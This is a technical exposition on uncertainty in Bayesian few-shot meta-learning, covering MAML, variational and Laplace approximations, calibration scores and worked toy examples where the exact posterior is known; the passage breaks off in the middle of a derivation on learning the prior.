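# Uncertainty estimates in Bayesian few-shot meta-learning, and how far variational and Laplace approximations can be trusted

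## Few-shot tasks, Bayesian models of them, and how uncertainty is scored

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of labelled examples. A neural network trained from scratch usually needs thousands. Few-shot methods need fewer because they first train on many small, similar tasks and carry over what those tasks have in common. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe it as improving the learning algorithm over many tasks, whereas ordinary training improves a model's predictions over many examples.

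A learner with five examples will often be wrong, so it helps to have a measure of how wrong it might be. Bayesian few-shot methods try to provide one by keeping a range of possible solutions to the new task, weighting each by its probability, and averaging over them. Nobody can compute that average exactly for neural networks, so every practical method approximates it, and the reliability of the uncertainty estimates depends largely on the quality of the approximation.

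### Two example tasks

The standard image benchmark goes back to *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). In an N-way k-shot task, the learner receives k labelled images from each of N classes it never saw in training (the support set) and is tested on sorting further images (the query set) into those classes. A 5-way 1-shot task therefore has five labelled images, and random guessing scores 20%. The paper also introduced miniImageNet, which has 60,000 colour images in 100 classes, 20 of them set aside for testing. Its training procedure copies the test by picking a few classes and a small support set, predicting the labels of a query set, adjusting the network, and repeating with other classes.

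The other example is a regression problem. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) uses tasks in which the learner must recover a sine wave from 5, 10 or 20 points. Each task has its own amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and its own phase between 0 and π, and the inputs x lie between −5 and 5.

### Why several answers fit the same support set

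In the sine task, each curve has the form y = A sin(x + b). If the support set is the single point y = 1 at x = 0, the curve with A = 1 and b = π/2 passes through it, and so do the curves with A = 2 and b = π/6 or b = 5π/6. At x = π/2, these three curves have heights 0, 1.73 and −1.73. Nothing in the support set favours any of them.

The sine curve can also be written as y = u sin x + v cos x, with two unknowns, u and v, so a second point normally determines it if the measurements are exact. If they are noisy, the points must also be far enough apart. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the points are at x = 0 and x = 0.1. Solving for u, the height of the curve at x = π/2, means dividing by sin(0.1). This gives u an error of about 4.2, while the largest amplitude any task can have is 5. The two points therefore leave the height of the curve a quarter of a wave away almost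 undetermined.

Image tasks have the same problem. Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, built tasks from photographs of celebrities in which all the positive examples share three attributes, but the true rule uses only two of them. Any two of the three attributes classify the support set perfectly, so three different classifiers are equally justified, and they disagree on new photographs. The same paper has a regression version in which half of the tasks are sine waves and half are straight lines, and a few points from a short range of x can fit either.

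Experience with earlier tasks narrows the set of possible functions, since a learner trained only on sine waves can rule out every other shape. But that experience cannot make up for information missing from the support set.

### The hierarchical model

Bayesian statistics describes this situation with a model in three layers. Shared parameters θ are common to all tasks. Each task j has task parameters φ<sub>j</sub>, which vary from task to task according to a prior distribution p(φ<sub>j</sub> | θ). The data D<sub>j</sub> of the task depend on φ<sub>j</sub> alone. For J tasks the model reads

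$$p(D_1,\dots,D_J,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_J\mid\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(D_j\mid\phi_j)\,p(\phi_j\mid\theta).$$

In the sine example, φ could be just the amplitude and phase, and θ would describe which amplitudes and phases are common. In a neural network, φ is the full list of weights for one task, and θ describes which weights are plausible before any data from that task arrive. Tasks influence one another only through θ (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018, *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*), so a better estimate of θ helps with every task.

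When a new task arrives with a support set S, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution over task parameters after seeing S:

$$p(\phi\mid S,\theta)=\frac{p(S\mid\phi)\,p(\phi\mid\theta)}{p(S\mid\theta)}.$$

Here p(S | φ) is the probability that weights φ assign to the support labels, with the inputs taken as known. To predict the label y* of a query input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive distribution:

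$$p(y^*\mid x^*,S,\theta)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid S,\theta)\,d\phi.$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the support labels with the task parameters averaged out under the prior:

$$p(S\mid\theta)=\int p(S\mid\phi)\,p(\phi\mid\theta)\,d\phi.$$

The marginal likelihood makes the posterior integrate to one. It also measures how well θ explains a task, so many methods learn θ by maximising it over the training tasks. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and Grant and colleagues interpret MAML, described below, as a rough form of it.

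Both integrals run over every weight in the network. The network that Finn, Abbeel and Levine used for sine waves is small by modern standards, with two hidden layers of 40 units and 1,761 weights and biases. A grid with only ten values for each would take 10<sup>1761</sup> evaluations.

### Parameter uncertainty and label uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is the spread of the posterior over φ. Label uncertainty is the spread of the predicted labels, and it has two causes: the parameters are uncertain, and the labels would be noisy even if the parameters were known. For a numerical label, where weights φ predict the value f<sub>φ</sub>(x*) with noise variance σ², the two contributions add up:

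$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*)=\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\phi}\big(f_\phi(x^*)\big).$$

If the posterior in the one-point example gave each of the three curves a weight of one third, their heights at x = π/2 would have a variance of 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would add 0.09 to that variance, so the prediction would have a standard deviation of about 1.45, nearly all of it from parameter uncertainty.

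For class labels the usual measure of spread is entropy, written H, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives the corresponding split:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\phi\,p(y\mid x,\phi)\big)}_{\text{all label uncertainty}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\phi\,H\big(p(y\mid x,\phi)\big)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{I(y;\phi)}_{\text{from parameter uncertainty}}.$$

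The last term, the mutual information, is large when different plausible weights make confident predictions that contradict each other. For example, suppose a posterior has only two settings of the weights, equally probable. If both give "dog" a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction is 50%, and more examples will not help. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the averaged prediction is again 50%, but a single well-chosen example could show which is right. The distinction matters when deciding whether to collect more data, but the two parts of the uncertainty are hard to estimate in practice. In Valdenegro-Toro's comparison on a toy regression problem, both could be unstable when the training set was small, as it always is in few-shot learning.

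### MAML

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, is the method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine on which several Bayesian few-shot methods build. It learns a set of starting weights θ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent solve a new task. Training runs in two loops. The inner loop takes one task, starts at θ, and moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error on the support set. The outer loop then measures the error of the moved weights on the query set and adjusts θ so that this error falls, summed over a batch of tasks. One formula contains both:

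$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\underbrace{\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,S_i)}_{\phi_i\ \text{(inner loop)}},\;Q_i\big).$$

S<sub>i</sub> and Q<sub>i</sub> are the support and query sets of task i, α is the step size, and 𝓛 is the loss, usually squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. The outer loop scores the adapted weights on examples the inner loop did not use, so θ improves only if those weights generalise.

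MAML's outer loop differentiates through the inner gradient step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tested a version that leaves these out. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, it reached 48.1% accuracy against 48.7% for full MAML, a difference well within the error bars, and the computation ran about a third faster. Classifiers that start from networks pretrained on much larger image collections have long since exceeded these 2017 figures.

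After a few gradient steps on points from only one half of the input range, a network that starts from MAML's learned initialization also predicts the sine wave correctly in the other half, unlike a network that starts from ordinary pretraining. But MAML returns a single set of weights φ<sub>i</sub> for each support set, so its output doesn't show when another curve fits the points just as well.

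### Three approximations to the posterior

The cheapest approximation is a **point estimate**. It replaces the posterior with a single value φ̂ and the integral with a single prediction:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,S,\theta)\approx p(y^*\mid x^*,\hat\phi).$$

A common choice for φ̂ is the peak of the posterior, the value that maximises log p(S | φ) + log p(φ | θ). MAML's adapted weights are also a point estimate, although a few gradient steps may not reach a peak. A point estimate sets parameter uncertainty to zero, leaving only the noise. In the example with three curves, the standard deviation at x = π/2 would drop from 1.45 to 0.3. A classifier with point-estimated weights still outputs probabilities, and these may be reasonable, but they don't account for the other weights that would have fitted the support set.

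**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. "Closest" refers to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The obstacle is that nobody can compute the distance to an unknown posterior. A short derivation gets around it. For any value of φ, the definition of conditional probability gives

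$$\log p(S\mid\theta)=\log p(S,\phi\mid\theta)-\log p(\phi\mid S,\theta).$$

The left side does not contain φ, so averaging both sides over any distribution q(φ) leaves it unchanged. Subtracting and adding log q(φ) on the right then produces two terms:

$$\log p(S\mid\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(S,\phi\mid\theta)-\log q(\phi)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\phi)-\log p(\phi\mid S,\theta)\big]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})}.$$

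Because the KL term cannot be negative, the remaining term never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, hence its name: the variational lower bound, or evidence lower bound (ELBO). It involves only quantities that one can compute or estimate by sampling from q. With θ fixed the left side is a constant, so raising the ELBO by some amount lowers the KL divergence by exactly the same amount. This is the sense in which, as *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) puts it, inference becomes an optimisation problem. The ELBO also has a form that shows what it rewards:

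$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(S\mid\phi)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi\mid\theta)\big).$$

The distribution q should fit the support set and stay near the prior. The KL term here measures how far q is from the prior. This is easy to confuse with q's distance from the posterior, which is the gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood.

In meta-learning, training changes θ as well as q, so the left side of the identity changes too. A higher ELBO may then mean that the approximation is closer, that the prior explains the tasks better, or that the prior has shifted to give posteriors the simple family happens to match. The ELBO alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

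The most common simple family is the mean-field family, which treats every parameter as independent of the others:

$$q(\phi)=\prod_{k}q_k(\phi_k).$$

A mean-field Gaussian is attractive because it is small. For the sine network with 1,761 parameters, it needs one mean and one variance per parameter, or 3,522 numbers. A Gaussian that also records how the parameters vary together needs about 1.55 million variances and covariances. However, the mean-field family cannot represent trade-offs in which one weight must be smaller if another is larger, and these are common in networks. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, illustrates the result with a two-dimensional Gaussian, where the approximation is typically too narrow.

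The **Laplace approximation** starts from the peak φ* of the posterior and asks how sharply the posterior falls off around it. It expands the logarithm of the joint probability to second order:

$$\log p(S,\phi\mid\theta)\approx\log p(S,\phi^*\mid\theta)-\tfrac12(\phi-\phi^*)^{\top}H\,(\phi-\phi^*).$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(S, φ | θ) at φ*. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope at a peak is zero. Taking the exponential of the right side gives the shape of a Gaussian, so

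$$p(\phi\mid S,\theta)\approx\mathcal{N}(\phi^*,\,H^{-1}).$$

Strong curvature means a narrow Gaussian, and weak curvature a wide one. The integral of the same Gaussian gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood, which Grant and colleagues use for meta-learning:

$$p(S\mid\theta)\approx p(S\mid\phi^*)\,p(\phi^*\mid\theta)\,\det(H/2\pi)^{-1/2}.$$

The method is popular because it can be added to a network after ordinary training. *Laplace Redux* (2021) stresses that the only extra step is inverting the Hessian, though for a large network this takes so much computation that practitioners simplify the matrix first. The approximation is local. If the posterior has three separate peaks, as with the three curves, the Gaussian covers only one. Even within a single peak, if the shape is odd, the Gaussian can put probability on weights that fit the data badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires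 thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, attributes this underfitting to directions in which the weights can change without changing the network's function. The Gaussian does not follow the true posterior as it bends along these directions.

### Amortised inference

Variational inference as described so far runs a new optimisation for each task, and a few-shot learner may meet thousands of tasks. Amortised inference instead trains one network, or one shared procedure, with parameters ψ, which takes a support set as input and outputs the approximate posterior q<sub>ψ</sub>(φ | S). Training raises the sum of the ELBOs over many tasks, and afterwards a new task needs little more computation than one pass through the network. Hospedales and colleagues explain that the method is called amortised because the iterative optimisation has already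 been done during meta-training.

The shared procedure can use gradient steps on the shared weights instead of a separate network. The probabilistic version of MAML by Finn, Xu and Levine places its approximate posterior this way, which adds far fewer parameters.

Amortisation adds its own error. Even if the family contains a good approximation for some task, the network may output a worse one, because it learned to do well on average across tasks. This error is probably most harmful on tasks unlike the training tasks, which is also where a user would most want a reliable measure of uncertainty.

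### Scoring predictions

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if the reverse is true. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security.

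The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main measure. It sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the fraction of them that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. The following example uses ten invented predictions for query pictures, divided into two bins.

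| Bin | Confidences | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 4 of 6 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.183 = 0.15. The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. With a single bin, these errors would partly cancel and the ECE for the same ten predictions would be 0.07, so the ECE depends on the choice of bins.

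Two other scores need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,S_n).$$

S<sub>n</sub> is the support set of the task from which query example n comes. Many papers report the same quantity without the minus sign, as test log-likelihood. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where o<sub>nc</sub> is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

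$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(p_{nc}-o_{nc})^2.$$

Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, also divide the Brier score by the number of classes C, which makes it one fifth as large on a 5-way task. Comparing Brier scores across papers therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

The NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a 5-way classifier gives 95% to one class and 1.25% to each of the others. If the favoured class is right, the NLL is 0.05 and the Brier score is 0.003. If it is wrong, the NLL is 4.4 and the Brier score is 1.88. The Brier score can never exceed 2, while the NLL is unbounded, so a few confident errors can dominate it.

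Both are proper scoring rules, which means that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. ECE lacks this property. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the standard counterexample: a predictor that always returns the overall frequency of each outcome is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In balanced 5-way tasks, this predictor gives every class a probability of 20%, is right 20% of the time and so has an ECE of zero, even though it ignores the support set. Its poor predictions do show up in its NLL, which is log 5, or about 1.61.

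### Two questions for every method

Every Bayesian few-shot method raises two separate questions, whether its approximate posterior is close to the true one and whether its predictions are calibrated. Researchers often answer one and draw conclusions about the other, partly because measuring calibration requires only labelled query examples, while measuring closeness requires a true posterior to compare with. A formula gives the true posterior on small problems, and a long sampling run can serve as a reference on somewhat larger ones.

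If the model is right, exact Bayesian inference is calibrated on average. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to check approximate posteriors. The check draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, computes the approximate posterior, and counts how often its intervals contain the parameters that produced the data. With the exact posterior, 95% intervals contain them 95% of the time. In one test, Cai and colleagues made a Gaussian posterior three times too narrow, which would reduce the coverage of 95% intervals to about 49%. Without access to the true posterior, their procedure gave a widening factor of 3.08. However, a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass the check.

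*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) states that exact Bayesian posteriors generally do not give calibrated predictions when the model is misspecified. A few-shot model can be misspecified because the learned prior does not suit the new task, the new task comes from a different source than the training tasks, or the noise does not have the assumed form. Even a perfect approximation of the posterior reproduces these errors. When the model is correct, exact Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to be calibrated only on average over tasks, so the predictions for a particular support set can still be far off.

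Good predictions do not show that an approximate posterior is accurate either. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise was everywhere larger than the model assumed. A simple variational approximation matched the exact posterior almost perfectly. They then widened the approximation in steps. Each step took it further from the exact posterior but improved the test log-likelihood, because the extra parameter uncertainty made up for the missing noise. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the best test log-likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99, so a researcher who chose by that score could not tell that the slope was positive, though its true value was 1.

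The same thing happens with methods in real use. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) compared ten inference methods and found that test log-likelihood can be a misleading measure of the quality of uncertainty estimates. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, compared several methods with a reference posterior. Some methods with excellent predictions still tended to greatly overestimate or underestimate their uncertainty, and achieving both good accuracy and the intended coverage required careful tuning.

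## Two small problems where the exact answer is known

Linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise has a formula for the true posterior. In logistic classification with a single weight, the posterior depends on only one variable, so a few lines of code can integrate it numerically. The two problems below use these models to test the approximations with one labelled example each, the least data a task can offer.

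### Regression with two weights

The model predicts a number from two inputs, y = φ<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + noise. Under the prior, the weights φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The support set is a single example at x = (1, 1) with label y.

For this model the posterior is Gaussian. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the prior precision plus a term from the data. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, apply the same formula inside each layer of a network. Here it gives

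$$\Lambda=I+\frac{1}{0.25}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\Lambda^{-1}=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each weight has posterior mean 4y/9 and variance 5/9, or about 0.56. The weights have correlation −0.8 because the example constrains their sum φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> but gives no information about their difference.

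A mean-field Gaussian has no correlation to set, only a variance for each weight, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>. With the correct mean, its KL divergence from the posterior is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\big(5a_1+5a_2-\log a_1-\log a_2-\log 9-2\big),$$

where the 5s are the diagonal entries of Λ and 9 is its determinant. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>2</sub> = 1/5. That is the variance φ<sub>1</sub> would have if somebody told us φ<sub>2</sub> exactly, and it is well under half of the true 0.56. Putting 0.2 back into the formula gives a KL divergence of log(5/3), or 0.51 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The ELBO falls short of the log marginal likelihood by the same 0.51.

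Users mostly care about predictions, and the mean-field approximation can make their variance too large or too small. The variance of the predicted mean at a query input x is x<sup>⊤</sup>Σx for the exact posterior and 0.2(x<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>²) for the mean-field one. The last two columns give the share of new labels that would fall inside nominal 95% intervals, which include label noise, if the model is right.

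| Query input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Coverage, mean-field | Coverage, point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 98% | 85% |
| (1, 0) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 86% | 73% |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.40 | 71% | 49% |

The exact posterior is a thin ellipse, with variance 1/9 along the direction of the sum and 1 along the direction of the difference. Mean-field inference replaces it with a circle of variance 1/5. At (1, 1), the input in the example, the prediction depends only on the sum, so mean-field inference overestimates the variance. At (1, −1), the prediction depends only on the difference, which the example gave no information about. The exact variance there is still 2, as it was before the example, but mean-field inference gives a fifth of that.

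In this problem, mean-field is overconfident about each weight but only sometimes about its predictions. In a calibration test, its predictions would look slightly too cautious if the query inputs resembled the support input, and overconfident if the query inputs were scattered in all directions.

The Laplace approximation is exact on this problem because the log posterior is quadratic, provided the full Hessian is kept. To reduce computation in large networks, people often keep only the diagonal of the Hessian and invert that. Here this gives a variance of 1/5 for each weight, the same as the mean-field answer. The intervals from a point estimate include only the label noise.

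### Factorised Gaussians in general

The result holds for any number of weights. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that when the true posterior is Gaussian, the best factorised Gaussian has variance 1/Λ<sub>ii</sub> for weight i, and that this never exceeds the true variance. They credit an earlier statement of the formula to Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. The KL divergence also equals the difference in entropy between the two distributions, which gives a second way to calculate the 0.51 nats.

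In high dimensions, though, a small entropy gap is not evidence of good error bars, because the estimated variances can still be far too small. Margossian and Saul work out the case where every pair of weights has the same correlation ε. As the number of weights grows, the estimated variance of each shrinks to 1 − ε of its true value, while the entropy gap per weight goes to zero. By their formulas, 1,000 weights with pairwise correlation 0.8 would each get about a fifth of their true variance, and the ELBO would fall short by only 3.6 nats in total, or 0.004 per weight.

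The theorem gives no guarantee for posteriors that are not Gaussian. Margossian and Saul ran mean-field inference on five Bayesian models from the statistics literature and compared its variances with those from long sampling runs. Some individual variances were too large, but within each model they were too small on average. When they tried a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, mean-field inference fitted one and missed the other, so it can understate the variance by any amount if the peaks are far enough apart. This mixture is closer than any single Gaussian to the sine curves of the one-point regression task.

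*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) shows that a different measure of closeness cannot remove this error, only shift it to other quantities. If the true distribution has correlations, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three quantities: the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix. This holds however one chooses the approximation, and for non-Gaussian distributions too. The paper also orders the common divergences from those that give the smallest variances to those that give the largest. For the two-weight problem, these divergences give the results below. The exact variance per weight is 0.56, and the exact variances of the predicted mean are 0.22 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1).

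| Divergence minimised (q approximation, p posterior) | Variance per weight | Variance of predicted mean, both inputs | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.12 | 0.24 | none of the three |
| KL(q‖p), as in the ELBO | 0.20 | 0.40 | precisions |
| Rényi divergence of order ½ | 0.33 | 0.67 | determinant |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.56 | 1.11 | variances |
| Score-based, averaged over p | 0.91 | 1.82 | none of the three |

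The score-based divergences compare the slopes of the two log densities, and the Rényi divergence interpolates between the two KL divergences. Every row gives the same predictive variance for both inputs, although the exact variances differ by a factor of nine. Even in the row with exact weight variances, the predictive variance is five times too large at (1, 1) and almost two times too small at (1, −1). Ignoring the correlation between the weights affects the predictions more than the choice of divergence does.

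Mean-field inference underestimates variance more as the correlation gets stronger. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* (Turner, Berkes and Sahani, 2008), an earlier version of the 2011 chapter, studies a hidden quantity that drifts over time, where each value is λ times the last plus fresh noise of variance σ². Mean-field inference treats the time steps as independent, and Turner and colleagues show that none of the uncertainty about one step then reaches the next. They also point out that the approximation is most confident where it is worst. With λ = 0.99 and uninformative data, the true variance at each step is about 50σ² and the mean-field variance is about 0.5σ², a hundred times too small. With λ = 0.9, it is about ten times too small.

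### Giving the KL term less weight

Many practical systems, in meta-learning and in language models, multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a weight β below one. The usual motive is to stop the prior from holding the task parameters so tightly that the support set hardly moves them. The two-weight problem shows the price. The objective is now

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(S\mid\phi)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi\mid\theta)\big),$$

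and its best mean-field variance satisfies 1/a = 1 + 4/β. With β = 1 this is 5, as before. With β = 0.15 it is 27.7, so the variance of each weight drops from 0.2 to 0.036, against a true 0.56. The variance of the predicted mean falls to 0.07 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). At (1, −1) it ought to be 2, and a nominal 95% interval for the label now contains it 54% of the time.

A β of 0.15 has the same effect on the optimum as counting the support example 1/0.15, or 6.7, times. Copies of an example add no information, so the extra confidence is unjustified. The harm depends on the variational family. With a Gaussian that keeps the correlation, the same β lowers the variance of each weight only from 0.56 to 0.51, and the variance at (1, −1) stays at 2. The unjustified confidence is confined to the direction that the example informed, where the variance falls from 0.22 to 0.04. The mean-field family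 cannot confine it to that direction, so every prediction becomes overconfident.

The weighted objective is also no longer a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. If the label is y = 1, the log marginal likelihood is −1.55, the mean-field ELBO is −2.06, and the weighted objective reaches −0.76. Comparing the weighted objective's values across priors or models therefore has no clear meaning.

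### One positive example

The other problem is classification with a single weight φ. The probability of a positive label at input x is g(φx), where g(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) is the logistic function. The prior is N(0, 100), which is wide, and the support set is one positive example at x = 1. The posterior is therefore

$$p(\phi\mid S)\;\propto\;g(\phi)\,e^{-\phi^2/200}.$$

The log posterior peaks where its slope is zero, which means 1 − g(φ) = φ/100 and gives φ* = 3.36. The curvature there is g(1 − g) + 1/100 = 0.0425, so the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1/√0.0425 = 4.9. It puts 24% of its mass on weights below zero, where a positive label at x = 1 is less likely than a negative one.

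The exact moments need only one numerical integral. Because g(φ) + g(−φ) = 1, the marginal likelihood is exactly ½, and the posterior average of φ² is 100, the same as under the prior. The posterior mean is 200 times the prior average of the slope g′(φ), which is 0.0393 by numerical integration. This gives a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of √(100 − 7.85²) = 6.2. About 5% of the posterior mass lies below zero.

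| | Point estimate | Laplace | Best Gaussian in KL(q‖p) | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 3.4 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Mass below zero | 0% | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Probability of a positive at x = 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The Laplace approximation is inaccurate because the posterior is skewed. For negative weights φ, the likelihood falls off like e<sup>φ</sup>, so the posterior drops quickly. For positive φ, the likelihood levels off near 1, and once φ reaches about 10 the positive label is practically certain, so only the wide prior brings the posterior down. The posterior looks much like the right half of the prior with a softened edge at zero.

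Its peak sits close to that edge, where the likelihood is still curved. The likelihood contributes about three quarters of the curvature at the peak, but this contribution disappears a little further right. The Laplace approximation extends the curvature at the peak to both sides, so it puts far too much mass below zero and too little on large weights. The exact probability that φ exceeds 10 is 32%, but the Laplace approximation gives 9%.

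The Laplace posterior is narrower than the exact one, yet it gives a less confident prediction, 0.74 against 0.92. The prediction depends on how much of the posterior mass lies on the wrong side of zero, which the standard deviation doesn't measure. The point estimate is overconfident instead. If tasks came from this prior, a second label at x = 1 would be positive 92% of the time, and the average NLL would be 0.28 for the exact posterior, 0.30 for the point estimate and 0.38 for Laplace. On this query, then, using the approximate posterior gives a worse prediction than ignoring uncertainty.

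The Gaussian shape explains only part of this error. The third column of the table shows the Gaussian that maximises the ELBO. Its standard deviation is too small, as usual, but it is centred in the right place, and its prediction agrees with the exact one to two decimals. The variational fit depends on the posterior across the whole region where the approximation has mass, whereas Laplace uses the height and curvature at one point.

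The width of the prior matters just as much. With a prior variance of 1 instead of 100, the exact posterior has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.91, and Laplace gives 0.40 and 0.90. Both predict a positive with probability 0.59. Over the range of weights that this narrower prior makes likely, the likelihood curves only slightly and the posterior is nearly Gaussian. A learned prior that is narrow in the right places could make Laplace approximations accurate on few-shot tasks, although one that is narrow in the wrong place would make the exact posterior bad too.

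### How many examples a Laplace approximation needs

The classical justification for Laplace approximations is that posteriors approach a Gaussian as the amount of data grows. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) gives error bounds that can be computed from a finite data set. The bounds cover the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event) and the errors in the mean and covariance. They do not require knowing the true parameters or having a correctly specified model.

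These bounds need many examples to be informative. In a logistic regression with five weights and a heavy-tailed prior, the bound on the error of the mean fell below the size of the mean itself only at about 1,300 examples, and the corresponding bound for the covariance needed about 3,000. A 5-way 1-shot task has five examples, and at few-shot sizes the bounds are too loose to show that the approximation is accurate. Because they are worst-case guarantees, the approximation may still be good with far fewer examples than the bounds need, as it was in the example with prior variance 1.

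The assumptions also fail. Kasprzak and colleagues assume a unique maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning one setting of the weights that makes the observed labels most probable. With one positive example at x = 1, no such estimate exists because g(φ) keeps rising as φ increases. The same happens in any logistic regression where some setting of the weights separates the classes perfectly, which is normal with five images and hundreds of features. Kasprzak and colleagues point out that a heavy-tailed prior leaves a heavy-tailed posterior when the data are one-dimensional and every label agrees with the sign of its input, as it does here.

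The bound on total variation gets looser as the number of weights grows. For logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, it scales as √(d²/n) for d weights and n examples, and the paper cites later work showing that this rate cannot be improved in general. If the constant stayed the same, the 1,761-weight sine network would need millions of examples per task for the bound to be small. This is only a rough guide, because networks are not logistic regressions and a learned prior adds information. Computing the bounds is also slow. With nine weights it took over eight hours on a laptop, mostly because of a search for the largest third derivative.

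### Learning the prior with point estimates

So far the prior has been given, but a meta-learner has to learn it, and errors in the posterior then feed into the prior used for every later task.

In a small model, each task j has one number φ<sub>j</sub>, drawn from N(θ, τ²), and one observation x<sub>j</sub>, drawn from N(φ<sub>j</sub>, 1). Suppose θ = 0 and five tasks give the observations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Averaging out φ<sub>j</sub> makes each observation a draw from N(0, 1 + τ²). The mean square of the five is 2, so maximum marginal likelihood gives 1 + τ² = 2 and τ² = 1. This estimate is rough with only five tasks, but it converges to the true value as the number of tasks grows.

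The tempting shortcut is to treat φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>5</sub> as unknowns and maximise the joint probability over them and τ² together. For a given τ², the best φ<sub>j</sub> is x<sub>j</sub>τ²/(1 + τ²). Substituting this leaves, up to a constant,

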